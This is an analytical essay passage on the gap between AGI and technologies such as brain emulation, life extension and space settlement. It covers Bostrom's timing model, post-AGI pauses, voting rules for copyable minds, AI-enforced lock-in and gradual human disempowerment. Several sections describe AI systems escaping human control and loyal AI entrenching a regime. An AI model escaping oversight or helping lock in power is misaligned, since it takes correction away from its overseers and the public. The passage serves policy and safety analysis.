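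Automated labs also need to interpret their results correctly. In 2023, the A-Lab in Berkeley reported that its robots had made 41 new materials in 17 days, but other chemists re-examined the data and argued that none of the materials was new. Biology may be even harder to automate. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told CNN that robots aren't close to doing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct.

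### How long earlier technologies took to spread

Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) is the classic study of why a powerful technology can take decades to raise productivity. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity rose quickly only in the next decade.

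The delay came mostly from factory design. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts that ran through the building, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, which let engineers arrange the machines in the order of the work. But this often required a new building, and owners didn't want to scrap factories that still made money.

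Later cases in medicine and spaceflight had very different delays.

| Technology | Enabling step | First practical use | Wide use | Years from enabling step to wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory electricity | Central power stations, 1882 | 1880s | Half of US factory power, about 1920 | About 40 |
| Statins, which lower cholesterol | First statin found, 1973 | US approval, 1987 | A quarter of Americans over 40, about 2012 | About 40 |
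| mRNA vaccines | Modified mRNA that avoids inflammation, 2005 | Authorisation, 2020 | Billions of doses, 2021 | 16 |
| Reusable orbital rockets | First booster landing by SpaceX, 2015 | First reuse, 2017 | Most SpaceX launches, by 2020 | About 5 |

Statins are the closest of these to a treatment for ageing, because healthy people take them for years to avoid dying later. The first large trial to show clearly that a statin reduced deaths followed 4,444 patients with heart disease for about five years and reported its results in 1994. That was 21 years after the discovery of statins and seven years after the first approval.

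The COVID vaccines show that faster design can save little time compared with what governments can save when they choose to. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within two days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. The remaining eleven months went mostly on testing and manufacturing. That was still faster than the years vaccines had usually taken, partly because governments paid for factories before they knew whether the vaccine worked, and companies ran stages of testing side by side.

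Another reason SpaceX could move quickly is that it built, launched and reused its own rockets, so it didn't have to persuade thousands of factory owners or doctors to change how they worked.

### Whether institutions will set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply David's argument to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products people build with those methods, and the adoption of those products. They think adoption will take decades because it can go no faster than people, organisations and institutions change. They expect safety requirements to slow it further in areas such as medicine, where mistakes can kill.

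Experience so far mostly fits their view. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years, and the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three.

The main reply is that AGI could do much of the work of adoption itself. Unlike an electric motor, it could plan the new factory, train the workers, rewrite the procedures and prepare applications to regulators. If it also controlled capable robots, it could build the factory. It could also help people start new companies instead of waiting for old ones to reorganise.

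Building the right software tool can already remove some research delays. Laura Luebbert and her colleagues asked AI agents to retrieve virus sequences from a public database, and even the strongest models weren't reliably accurate enough. When the team gave the agents a tool built for the task, accuracy rose to nearly 100%. AI could quickly remove thousands of similar obstacles if it could write such tools without being asked.

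The reply is weaker when a delay comes from someone's right to refuse. A regulator can insist on five years of data, and a town can reject a power station, however good the application is. AGI might persuade them or find another site, but it would still need permission to proceed, however quickly it did the paperwork. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about medicine and large construction projects as long as people keep these powers.

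The history of adoption also matters less for when these technologies first arrive than for how quickly they spread afterwards. A single well-funded laboratory could run the first brain emulation without any change in how ordinary organisations work. David's forty years are a better guide to how long most people would then wait to use it. Even the first cases of life extension and space settlement depend more on slow institutions, since life extension needs human trials and space settlement needs a large industry.

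### What speed-up the record supports

The evidence so far suggests that AI has sped up whole programmes of physical research by a factor of about 1 to 2. The factor for drug development is probably near 1.2, while short projects with quick tests, such as binder design, might reach 4. In the earlier emulation example, 17 years of remaining work would shrink to about 14 years at a factor of 1.2 and to 8.5 at a factor of 2. These factors are uncertain because most of the measurements come from companies that sell AI. These companies choose which results to publish and often guess how long the work would have taken without AI.

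This range is a poor estimate for AGI, because today's systems leave people to do the parts that AI can't, and those people limit the speed of the whole. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up the last few of those parts has the largest effect, so a laboratory could work at about twice its original speed for years and then accelerate sharply once AI took over those last parts. PATHFINDER's eightyfold saving in proofreading brain maps could therefore matter much more once the other steps are also faster.

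We can't tell from the record how much of the remaining work AGI could take over, or how much of it is waiting for cells, patients and permits. A better test would randomly assign AI to some expert laboratories and not others, then measure how long each took to get from a research question to a result that another laboratory had confirmed. If researchers repeated the test with each generation of AI, they could see whether the speedup was starting to increase before AGI arrived.

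## Arguments for changing the order or the length of the gap

Governments and funders could change the gap by delaying AI, pausing its development once AGI exists, or putting more money into emulation or ageing research. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed whether emulation should come before AI, and in 2026 he calculated how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligence. His answer is usually a few years at most, but it depends heavily on how he values distant years of life and on leaving future generations out of the calculation.

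### Emulation before AI

In 2002, Bostrom proposed *differential technological development*, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them. He thought people would probably develop most useful technologies eventually, so they have more influence over the order in which technologies arrive than over which ones do.

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* discusses three reasons for wanting emulation before designed AI. We know what human minds can do, so an emulation should be easier to predict. An emulation would also start with human motives. Progress from emulation to superintelligence might also be slower, which would give people more time to react. But knowing how a person behaves doesn't tell us how the same mind would behave after being altered to be much smarter, and human motives include ambition and cruelty.

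A more serious problem is that emulation wouldn't replace AI. Somebody, perhaps the emulations themselves, would probably go on to build designed AI, so humanity would face two dangerous transitions instead of one. Let *a* be the risk of catastrophe if AI comes first, *e* the risk from emulation, and *b* the risk from AI that arrives after emulation. Emulation first is safer only if:

(1 − *e*)(1 − *b*) > 1 − *a*

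If *a* is 20% and *e* is 10%, *b* must be below about 11%. Emulations would therefore have to cut the risk from AI almost in half to keep the total risk from rising. Bostrom thought they might help, since emulated researchers running at high speed could do more safety work before AI arrived.

Binder's cost estimates make this less likely, because the first emulations would be few and would think at most five times faster than people. He also doubts they would be more trustworthy than AI. Developers can inspect an AI system's internal states and will have spent far more effort testing it, while an emulated person would be living in circumstances no human has experienced.

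### How long to wait for superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only the interests of people who already exist (a *person-affecting* view). Nearly all of them will die within decades without much better medicine. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

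In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If it goes well, rejuvenation treatments give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which works out at about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With *x* as the chance that it goes badly, launching increases life expectancy if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. The threshold is so high because people would live 35 times as many more years if superintelligence succeeded as they would without it. If superintelligence left ageing untreated and added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

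People can also wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom calculates the best waiting time *t* as:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk of catastrophe if AI is launched today, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly risk of dying is *m*₀ before the launch (1/40) and *m*₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best.

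Suppose the risk is 20% today and falls by a tenth of its value each year, so *r* is about 0.105. The formula gives a wait of eight months. Waiting a full year would cut the risk from 20% to 18%, but about 2.5% of people would die of ordinary causes in the meantime. The chance of surviving both would be 0.975 × 0.82, almost exactly the 80% chance from launching at once.

In the model, waiting three years instead of eight months to launch advanced AI would reduce the average person's expected years of life by less than 1% and lower the risk of extinction to under 15%. Even someone who cares only slightly about future generations could reasonably prefer the longer wait.

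Bostrom advises developers to reach AGI quickly, then pause briefly before using it at full scale, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help them. In one scenario in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year and 5% a year for the following five years. The best pause in that scenario is 1.3 years whether the initial risk is 20% or 50%, because that is when the fast progress ends.

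### If rejuvenation comes late

The model assumes that people are rejuvenated as soon as superintelligence succeeds, but the earlier estimate for a treatment that adds twenty healthy years was 5 to 25 years after AGI. If people keep dying at the old rate until treatments arrive, *m*₁ in the formula becomes 1/*V*, where *V* is the average number of years people can expect to live after a successful launch.

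The table applies this to the same example, with a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year. The first row matches Bostrom's results, and the others are a new calculation. The last two columns use a discount rate of 3%, so each year of life counts 3% less than the year before. The highest acceptable risk comes from comparing launching immediately with never launching.

| Delay from superintelligence to rejuvenation | Expected years after a successful launch | Best wait, no discounting | Best wait, 3% discounting | Highest acceptable risk, 3% discounting |
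|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,400 | 8 months | 2.6 years | 44% |
| 1 year | 1,366 | 8 months | 2.9 years | 43% |
| 10 years | 1,099 | 9 months | 5.9 years | 31% |
| 30 years | 682 | 12 months | 14.1 years | 13% |

Without discounting, even a thirty-year delay changes little. More than half of the people alive at the launch would die before the treatments arrived, but the rest would gain so many centuries that the average would stay very high. With discounting, the best wait before launch more than doubles if rejuvenation takes ten years, and if it takes thirty, never launching would be better than launching at a risk of 20%.

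Other benefits could restore the case for speed. If life became twice as good on the day of the launch, the discounted wait would fall to zero with a ten-year delay and to about three months with a thirty-year delay. The case for speed therefore depends on either valuing distant centuries very highly or getting large improvements well before rejuvenation.

A long delay between superintelligence and rejuvenation treatments would also change who gains from an early launch. Bostrom argues that the old and the sick should generally want superintelligence sooner, because they are less able to wait, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the optimal wait for society. This is right if treatments come quickly. But his main model gives everyone the same yearly risk of dying, while in reality a 75-year-old has about twelve years left. If treatments took thirty years, almost nobody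 of that age would live to receive them. An early launch would then expose the old to the risk of catastrophe without offering them rejuvenation, and people in their thirties and forties would have the most to gain.

If life extension came before superintelligence, far fewer people would die while waiting for safer AI. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, even without AGI. Waiting fifty years would then carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does at today's rates. In the scenario with the 1.3-year pause, an initial risk of 50% would justify a pause of 6.3 years if death rates had already fallen to those of healthy 20-year-olds. This gives people who want slower AI a good reason to fund ageing research, although Bostrom considers such a breakthrough more plausible if AGI is still several decades away.

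### Future generations, consent and uncertain risks

Extinction would also prevent future people from existing. Bostrom deliberately leaves them out of his analysis and says that other factors would matter in choosing the best date overall. By contrast, he notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

The difference is large even with the same assumptions about AI. Suppose the only goal is to prevent extinction, and causes other than AI have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year. If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 29 years instead of eight months. By then the risk from AI would be under 1%, though humanity would have faced a 3% risk from other causes during the wait. Hardly anyone cares only about existing people or only about preventing extinction, so most people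 who accept these assumptions should prefer a wait between the two.

The surgery comparison is weakest on consent. A patient chooses an operation for herself, while a company or government that launches superintelligence chooses for eight billion people. Many of them would refuse, and a healthy 20-year-old has much more time to wait than an 80-year-old.

Delaying a launch also harms people without their consent, since about 170,000 people die every day. But most legal and moral traditions treat exposing someone to a new danger as worse than failing to cure them. Anyone who accepts that distinction should want some public decision before a launch, even if the average person would gain from it. The distinction doesn't determine which date the public should choose.

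The waiting time depends most on the initial risk and how fast it falls, and nobody can measure either. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a 50% initial risk justifies waiting 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10% a year. If it falls by only 1% a year, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately, because waiting reduces the risk so little. Someone who thinks safety research is going badly could therefore use the model to argue for launching sooner. Developers would also be estimating the risk of a product they want to sell.

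The model's definition of catastrophe is also incomplete because it covers only the chance that AI kills everyone. Bostrom points out that some people might survive a misaligned superintelligence, which would make a higher chance of misalignment acceptable. But those survivors might never receive the treatments that justified the risk. For people weighing their own interests, the relevant risk also includes surviving without the promised benefits.

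### Keeping control until humans can be upgraded

The entrepreneur Jed McCaleb wants humans to control AI for longer so that they can improve themselves first. In *We have to Upgrade*, a post on the forum LessWrong, McCaleb (2023) argues that people as they are now will lose control soon after AGI, and that AI's goals will be hard to keep in line with human ones. He adds that even an obedient AI would give terrible people more power. He concludes that humans must become superintelligent too, probably through devices that connect brains to computers, because uploading seems further off.

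In March 2023, he expected AGI in three to four years and a loss of human control two to three years after that, which puts the loss of control around 2029. He thought it would take about fifteen years before humans could upgrade themselves, which puts the upgrade around 2038. Closing that nine-year gap would require keeping control for longer, finishing the research sooner, or some of each.

Several people who replied to *We have to Upgrade* thought fifteen years was far too optimistic. One said that even a method that already worked in chimpanzees would probably need fifteen years of adaptation, ethical review and testing before people could use it. Another, who had left a neuroscience doctorate as AGI came to seem closer, thought humanity would need to delay AI by about twenty years. He also thought that working to delay AI would achieve more than putting the same effort into speeding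 up enhancement.

Shulman (2023) argues more basically, in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, that enhanced humans could keep up with AGI for only a few weeks or months, because AI would go on improving while their brains stayed much the same. A faster connection to computers wouldn't help much, since the limit is how fast people think. It would also be odd to give an AI that nobody trusts direct access to human brains. So enhancement would have to help mainly by improving the first decisions about AGI, such as how to make it safe.

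Shulman thinks emulation is a better option, because people could copy emulated minds, speed them up and gradually improve them. He suggests using early AGI to develop it. The earlier estimate for copying a particular person was one to four years, given a willing funder and a superintelligence already doing the research. That overlaps with McCaleb's two to three years of control after AGI, but people would have to keep control of the superintelligence during the research, and McCaleb expects that kind of system to escape them.

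A weaker AI would be easier to control but slower at research. In the earlier emulation example, reducing the speed-up factor from ten to three lengthens the wait from 1.7 years to 5.7. Anyone planning to keep AI limited until people can upload themselves therefore has to specify how capable the AI may become and how long everyone would respect that limit.

### Whether emulation research would backfire

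Starting emulation research now would leave less work for AGI, but it could also bring AGI closer. Shulman warns that understanding pieces of the brain could lead to AGI before anyone emulates a particular person. The forum post that calls emulation research net harmful raises the same concern. It predicts that researchers will have only partial results for years, because some cell types, brain regions and slow chemical changes are much harder to study than others.

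The author also considers several ways around the problem:

- Researchers could use machine learning to fill the gaps in their data. The author replies that this makes a model more capable without making it more human, so it loses the main safety advantage of copying a person.
- They could settle for a frozen model, which copies only fast electrical activity and can't learn, but the author thinks it would be of little use.
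- They could work in secret until the whole emulation was ready. A project that large would need many people and many years, and its methods would probably leak.

The post allows some exceptions. Mapping the brain's wiring may be safer than studying how it learns. An emulation project would also have fewer dangerous findings left to reveal if another group had already discovered the brain's learning methods. That is plausible, since the post mentions a company, Flourish, that has $500 million in funding and wants to find the brain's core algorithm.

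Binder thinks the danger from a modest research budget is tiny. He estimates that neuroscience contributes about 3% of AI progress and that $100 million is about 7% of one year's spending on relevant brain research. Multiplying the two suggests the money would bring AGI less than a day closer (0.2% of a year). His most pessimistic figures give about four days.

These conclusions can be reconciled. Binder's estimate comes largely from the past, when brain research had discovered little that AI developers could use. The post is about a project that gets close to success, and its author attributes the lack of past transfer to how little researchers had achieved. A small grant is therefore probably harmless. But a project large enough to put emulation before AGI would have to make the discoveries that the post warns about, so the risk is greatest for the projects that could change the order.

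Binder still doesn't recommend much early funding, because he thinks it would achieve little. He estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would shorten the wait between AGI and emulation by about 0.3 months. Laboratories would spend the money slowly, and AGI could soon redo most of the work. He assumes that emulations would reduce the risk from AI only during a global ban on further AI development, since otherwise AI would be far ahead before they arrived. Even then, the earlier arrival matters only if the ban would have collapsed during those 0.3 months.

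If a ban has the same chance of collapsing every month and emulation takes *T* months, the chance that arriving *d* months earlier makes the difference is at most *d*/(2.718 × *T*). With *d* at 0.3 and *T* at 12, that is 0.9%. Binder uses 0.3%, since the timing is unlikely to be ideal. He then makes three more guesses:

- Emulations have a 10% chance of being useful for safety at all.
- If they are, there is a 10% chance that world politics allows a ban.
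- If both are true, getting emulations in time reduces the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points.

Multiplying these figures gives a reduction of about three in a million for $100 million. Binder thinks this is probably not worth the money, but that spending $10 million might be worthwhile, because the first few grants would do the most good per dollar.

This result depends heavily on the first two probabilities. If they were 30% instead of 10%, the benefit would be nine times as large, and $100 million would do more good per dollar than the $10 million he thinks might be worthwhile. He also counts only the reduction in risk from AI. Someone who wanted emulation so that dying people could upload themselves would need a different calculation, but the gain would still be only 0.3 months.

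### Delay, acceleration or a pause

Delaying AI, speeding up emulation and pausing after AGI affect the gap in different ways. The table uses the earlier example, in which AGI arrives at the start of 2031, when 17 years of emulation work remain, and makes that work ten times faster. The table ignores the minimum times set by physical processes.

| Policy | AGI arrives | Emulation arrives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
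| No change | Start of 2031 | Late 2032 | 1.7 years |
| Delay AGI by five years | Start of 2036 | Early 2037 | 1.2 years |
| Finish five extra years of emulation work before AGI | Start of 2031 | Early 2032 | 1.2 years |
| Pause for five years after AGI, without using it for research | Start of 2031 | Early 2037 | 6.2 years |
| Pause for five years after AGI, with research three times faster | Start of 2031 | Early 2036 | 5.2 years |

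Delaying AGI and speeding up emulation shorten the gap by the same amount, but the delay makes emulation arrive more than four years later than it otherwise would, while speeding up emulation brings it forward by six months. However, five years of additional progress on emulation would cost far more than the sums Binder considers.

A pause after AGI lengthens the gap unless people can use AGI for research during the pause. If they could use it at the full tenfold speed but stopped it from becoming more capable, emulation would arrive in late 2032, more than three years before the pause ended. That is the best case for McCaleb's plan, and it requires AI capable enough to transform neuroscience but still under control.

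For life extension and space settlement, the kind of work people do before AGI affects the gap more than the amount. Finishing a year of work early saves only about five weeks if AGI could do it ten times faster, but up to a full year if the time is spent on waiting that AGI can't shorten. Funders who want a shorter gap should therefore start long studies now, such as six-year trials of drugs against ageing and ten-year tests of sealed life-support systems. Binder doubts that emulation offers many such opportunities, because he expects its slowest step, learning how neurons change, to need help from AI close to AGI.

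People who are old or ill would lose the most from a delay before AGI. About 62 million people die each year, so if AI is going to produce effective treatments, each year of delay could lead to up to that many preventable deaths. Future generations would gain the most if researchers used the time to make AI safer. A five-year delay would matter much less for human settlement in space, which is probably at least thirty years after AGI. A delay would also make it more likely that people had a permanent outpost on the Moon before AGI arrived.

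Taxpayers and donors would pay for faster research on the other technologies, and nobody would have to wait longer for treatment. This makes faster research on ageing and life support relatively easy to defend. Faster emulation research is harder to defend because it might also speed up AI, and everyone would bear the consequences.

A pause after AGI would also harm the old and ill if it held up medical research. AI companies would lose income, and careful countries could lose their lead to less careful ones. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead, because it needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, while many of his scenarios call for pauses of more than a year. These longer pauses would need regulation or an agreement between competitors, and he worries that governments might exempt military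 projects, some countries might cheat, and a temporary ban might become permanent.

Computers and algorithms could also keep improving during a pause, so AI might advance suddenly when the pause ended. In the faster cases above, five years of limited AI would be long enough to develop emulation but not to upload many people, so most humans would still be biological when AI development resumed.

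## Political arrangements for a short or a long gap

If uploading followed AGI by only a year, governments would have almost no time to write laws for it. A fifty-year gap would give them plenty of time, but citizens might by then have lost much of their influence over government. Extra time therefore helps only while governments still depend on the people they govern.

### Gaps of one, ten and fifty years

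The most plausible gap after advanced AI is about one year for emulation, about ten for life extension and about fifty for a human settlement that doesn't need Earth. One person could live through all three, so governments may have to prepare for several gaps at once.

New institutions usually take years to build. Countries began negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1973, and it came into force in 1994. The Outer Space Treaty took only about three years to get from UN agreement on its main principles, in December 1963, to the first signatures, in January 1967. AI could draft treaties in minutes, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think that even superintelligence might not greatly shorten the negotiations (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, 2025).

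| Gap | What governments could build after AGI | What must exist before AGI | What can wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Emergency rules and short agreements between a few companies or countries | A legal status for uploads, limits on who can command AI, a rule that copies bring no extra votes | Permanent voting rights for digital minds |
| 10 years | Ordinary laws, a new regulator, perhaps one major treaty | Limits on who can command AI, a ban on large claims in space | Rules for people who live much longer |
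| 50 years | New constitutions, courts and international bodies | Limits on who can command AI, property and political rights that don't depend on people's work | Nearly all the details, if people keep the power to decide them |

Limits on who can command AI have to come first in every case, because anyone who used AI to seize a government could block all later reforms.

### Which problems can't wait for superintelligence

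MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss leaving most problems to a superintelligence that does what people want. They accept this for some work, such as searching for new drugs by hand, because AI will soon do it far better. This approach fails when a problem arrives before the AI that could solve it. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to take over a country, and would then control the superintelligence that came later.

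Some opportunities also disappear early. Political terms last years, so if the gap is short, the people in office when AGI arrives may make most of the decisions during it. In the earlier example, AGI arrives at the start of 2031 and emulation in late 2032, so the US president who takes office in January 2029 would be in office for both.

Agreements to share power are easiest to reach while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the United States and China promising that whichever develops superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Before the outcome is known, a country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of all future resources to a 20% chance of getting everything, since even a fifth would be enormous, but a country that has already won no longer has this reason to share.

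The weak point of this plan is enforcement. The countries would have to agree before AGI, but the AI that might enforce the winner's promise would exist only afterwards. The countries could reduce this problem by giving each other's inspectors access to large data centres from the start.

For a one-year gap, the most useful laws would take effect automatically. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a trigger in advance, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. A parliament could then debate a law for years, and little would be lost if the trigger never came. Somebody independent would still have to decide whether AI had reached the threshold, since companies would have reasons to deny it.

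### Votes and incomes when minds can be copied

Bostrom and Shulman argue that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds.

Suppose a country has 100 million human voters, who split 51 to 49, so the winning side leads by two million votes. A company runs 1,000 digital minds that support the losing side, and it doubles their number every month. After 11 months there are just over two million, enough to reverse the result. After 17 months there are 131 million, enough to outvote every human in the country.

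The copies would need to exist only on polling day. If each cost $1 an hour to run, running two million of them for an hour would cost about $2 million. At Binder's estimate of $40,000 an hour for each of the first uploads, the same number would cost $80 billion and need a thousand times as many chips as he expects to exist at the end of 2026. A country could therefore let its first uploads keep their votes with little risk, but giving votes to ordinary AI systems could be dangerous from the beginning.

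| Voting rule | Cost of reversing the example election | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One vote for each running mind | $2 million | Power goes to whoever copies fastest |
| One vote for each mind that has run for 18 years | $316 billion | Genuine newcomers wait 18 years |
| One vote shared by all copies of the same mind | Copying doesn't help | Copies that have lived apart for decades still share a vote |
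| A fixed share of seats for digital minds | Copying wins only those seats | An upload may lose their vote for the human seats |

The waiting period becomes less effective as computers get cheaper. If running costs halved every two years, the $316 billion would fall to about $50 billion. The law would also have to count calendar years, because a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human would live through eighteen subjective years in less than a week.

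Sharing one vote among copies is the best of these rules for a short gap, since officials could apply it without knowing how many copies will exist. But a company could evade it by training two million slightly different minds. Any voting rule that includes AI systems would therefore need some control over who can create them.

The same arithmetic applies to welfare payments. Suppose the country spends $1 trillion a year on a basic income of $10,000 for each of its 100 million adults, and extends it to digital minds on equal terms. If the original 1,000 minds double in number every month, after two years the same budget would be split among 17 billion recipients, who would each get $59 a year. A human population would take generations to strain a budget that much. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a universal safety net would need limits on digital reproduction almost immediately.

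Enforcing those limits would require knowing what runs on private computers. Bostrom and Shulman suggest an AI inspector that examines a machine, reports only whether it has found a crime, and then deletes its memory of everything else. This would protect privacy better than a human search, but only if people could verify the deletion. A one-year gap would leave little time to test such an inspector, so governments should probably start with large data centres, which are easier to find than home computers and hold far more minds.

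### The legal position of uploads and AI systems

The scan that Binder describes destroys the brain, so existing law would probably treat an uploaded person as dead. Heirs could inherit their property, and whoever owned the computer might claim to own the upload. Bostrom and Shulman think that an accurate emulation would be conscious and that the person would have survived, much as people survive a coma. On that view, owning the upload would be a form of slavery.

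A government with a year to prepare could put the person's property in a trust, forbid anyone to delete or copy the upload without a court's permission, and set a date for a fuller law, all without settling the philosophical questions. The restriction on copying would matter because two copies would both remember buying the same house and might both claim it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies might share some rights and responsibilities, including intellectual property.

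For AI systems, they propose two principles against discrimination. Beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience should have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. Equal moral status wouldn't require identical laws. A state could still limit the political power of illegally made copies, because otherwise people would have a reason to make more.

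Bostrom and Shulman say that an AI able to give informed consent shouldn't work without it, but consent is hard to protect because a company could design a mind that agrees to anything, or copy the most compliant worker a million times. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest more specific protections, including a right to leave certain conditions permanently. Without that right, an owner could respond to an AI's request to stop working by restarting an earlier copy of it.

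Some of these decisions can wait if people keep good records. Bostrom and Shulman want developers to store enough information to reconstruct their most advanced AI systems, and think that spending about 0.1% of the systems' running costs on this may be reasonable. Storage wouldn't excuse treating these minds badly, but it would allow a later society to compensate them, which would be impossible if they had been deleted.

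### Property for people who no longer earn much

Bostrom and Shulman also compare three ways to divide future wealth: all to humans, all to digital minds that could get far more wellbeing from the same resources, or 99.99% to those minds and 0.01% to humans. They favour the third as a compromise, because future wealth could be so large that even 0.01% would satisfy most human wants.

They suggest several possible minimums. One is a quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources for each person. That would be a million stars each, using MacAskill and Moorhouse's rough count of ten billion reachable galaxies with 100 billion stars each. A more generous option would leave about 10% of all accessible resources and wealth to the humans who exist at the start. If eight billion people shared that equally, each would get 12.5 billion stars.

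Distant stars won't provide income in the next fifty years, so people living through the coexistence period would need income from assets that already produce it, such as land, power stations and shares in AI companies. A government could leave the division of other galaxies to later generations, but it would have to settle who owns the first automated factories much sooner.

### How temporary rules could become permanent

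Governments facing a short gap have good reason to pass temporary rules, because they will know very little about the minds those rules affect. Bostrom and Shulman warn against making many permanent choices early, especially choices that could remove people's wish to reverse them. If a country gave votes to billions of digital minds, those minds could vote against losing them. A country that withheld votes for five years could still grant them later, but a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human would spend 5,000 subjective years without representation.

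But AGI might also make temporary rules last. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe lock-in as an event after which far fewer long-term outcomes remain likely. They argue that AGI would make it feasible for an institution to pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. It could work roughly like this:

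1. The founders store whole AI minds that understand the institution's goals. Backups and error-correcting codes keep the copies exact, whereas human judges can reinterpret a written constitution.
2. When a difficult case comes up, the institution starts a fresh copy and asks it to decide. The copy has had no experiences that could have changed its values.
3. Several copies with slightly different backgrounds vote on the answer, which removes random mistakes.
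4. Loyal AI systems do the work of officials, soldiers and police, so no human can stop the institution by refusing to obey.

Voting among copies could greatly reduce errors. If each of eleven copies had an independent 10% chance of getting a decision wrong, the majority would be wrong about 0.03% of the time. Voting wouldn't help if all eleven had the same flaw. The scheme also depends on developers learning to give AI systems exactly the goals they intend, which nobody can yet do reliably. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in is feasible but make no firm claim about how likely it is.

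Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in “most important century”*, called lock-in one of the weakest parts of his case that this century is unusually important. He said his discussion was "pretty hand-wavy" and relied partly on informal notes by Riedel. Later work by Finnveden and colleagues, which grew out of a draft by Riedel, fills in much of the missing argument. Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, objects that even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so nothing would last forever.

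But a regime that lasted 200 years would be permanent for anyone now alive, and it would require much less advanced technology. Finnveden and colleagues point out that rulers could first make their institutions secure for a few decades, then use that time to secure them for centuries. They might begin for an innocent reason, such as protecting people if AI sped up wars and revolutions. An emergency government could become permanent this way without anyone planning it.

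Hanson also criticises proposals for a central power strong enough to stop change for a while. His concern applies to temporary bans, because an authority that can enforce a ban against every country for ten years may be strong enough to keep it in place for a hundred. Bostrom's 2026 proposal for a pause after AGI largely avoids this problem, because the pause would end when a competitor caught up.

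Even without AI, temporary measures often outlast their intended term. Robert Peel brought back Britain's income tax in 1842 for three years, and Parliament has renewed it ever since. An expiry date is useful only if the people who decide on renewal could realistically refuse.

Different rules also need different defaults for when they end. Emergency powers should end automatically unless a legislature renews them. A ban on claiming the Moon should continue until countries agree on something better, because if it expired, a company could make claims that nobody could later undo. Fixed end dates are also risky. If a ban on copying uploads ended in 2036 and the first upload ran in 2037, the ban would have protected no one. It would be safer to count the ban's term from when the first upload runs.

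AGI could make expiry dates less reliable, but it could also make them more reliable. Bostrom and Shulman describe "treaty bots", AI systems that enforce an agreement between parties who don't trust each other. The parties could build one that stopped enforcing a rule on a set date, whatever either of them wanted by then. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist all changes except those made through a few approved processes, such as a democratic vote. The vote would need safeguards against mass copying of voters, which would otherwise make it easy to capture.

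### Losing influence during a long gap

The main danger of a long gap is that people lose economic and political influence before any technology lets them keep pace with AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen even if no AI system tried to seize power. Governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. AI could end that need.

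Competition would drive the change, and each step could be sensible for whoever took it. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to faster rivals, and a country that kept human officials and soldiers might fall behind others. Families and employers would expect automation and spend less on training, which would make people less useful and automation more attractive.

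Kulveit and colleagues compare the result with states that live on oil money. Rulers who don't need taxes from their citizens have less reason to listen to them. AI could also weaken two other limits on rulers, because robot police wouldn't refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and better surveillance could let rulers stop a protest before it started.

Pay for work now makes up about 60% of US national output. Suppose this share halved every ten years after AGI, while the economy grew by 7.4% a year, the Metaculus median for growth five years after AGI.

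| Years after AGI | Share of output paid to workers | Total pay, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 1.0 times |
| 10 | 30% | 1.0 times |
| 50 | 1.9% | 1.1 times |

With these inputs, which are only illustrative, total pay would never fall below its starting level, but after fifty years workers would receive less than 2% of income. People might therefore not notice the change in time. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of share *relative disempowerment*. It would become *absolute* if AI companies outbid people for land and energy and ordinary families could no longer afford food or housing.

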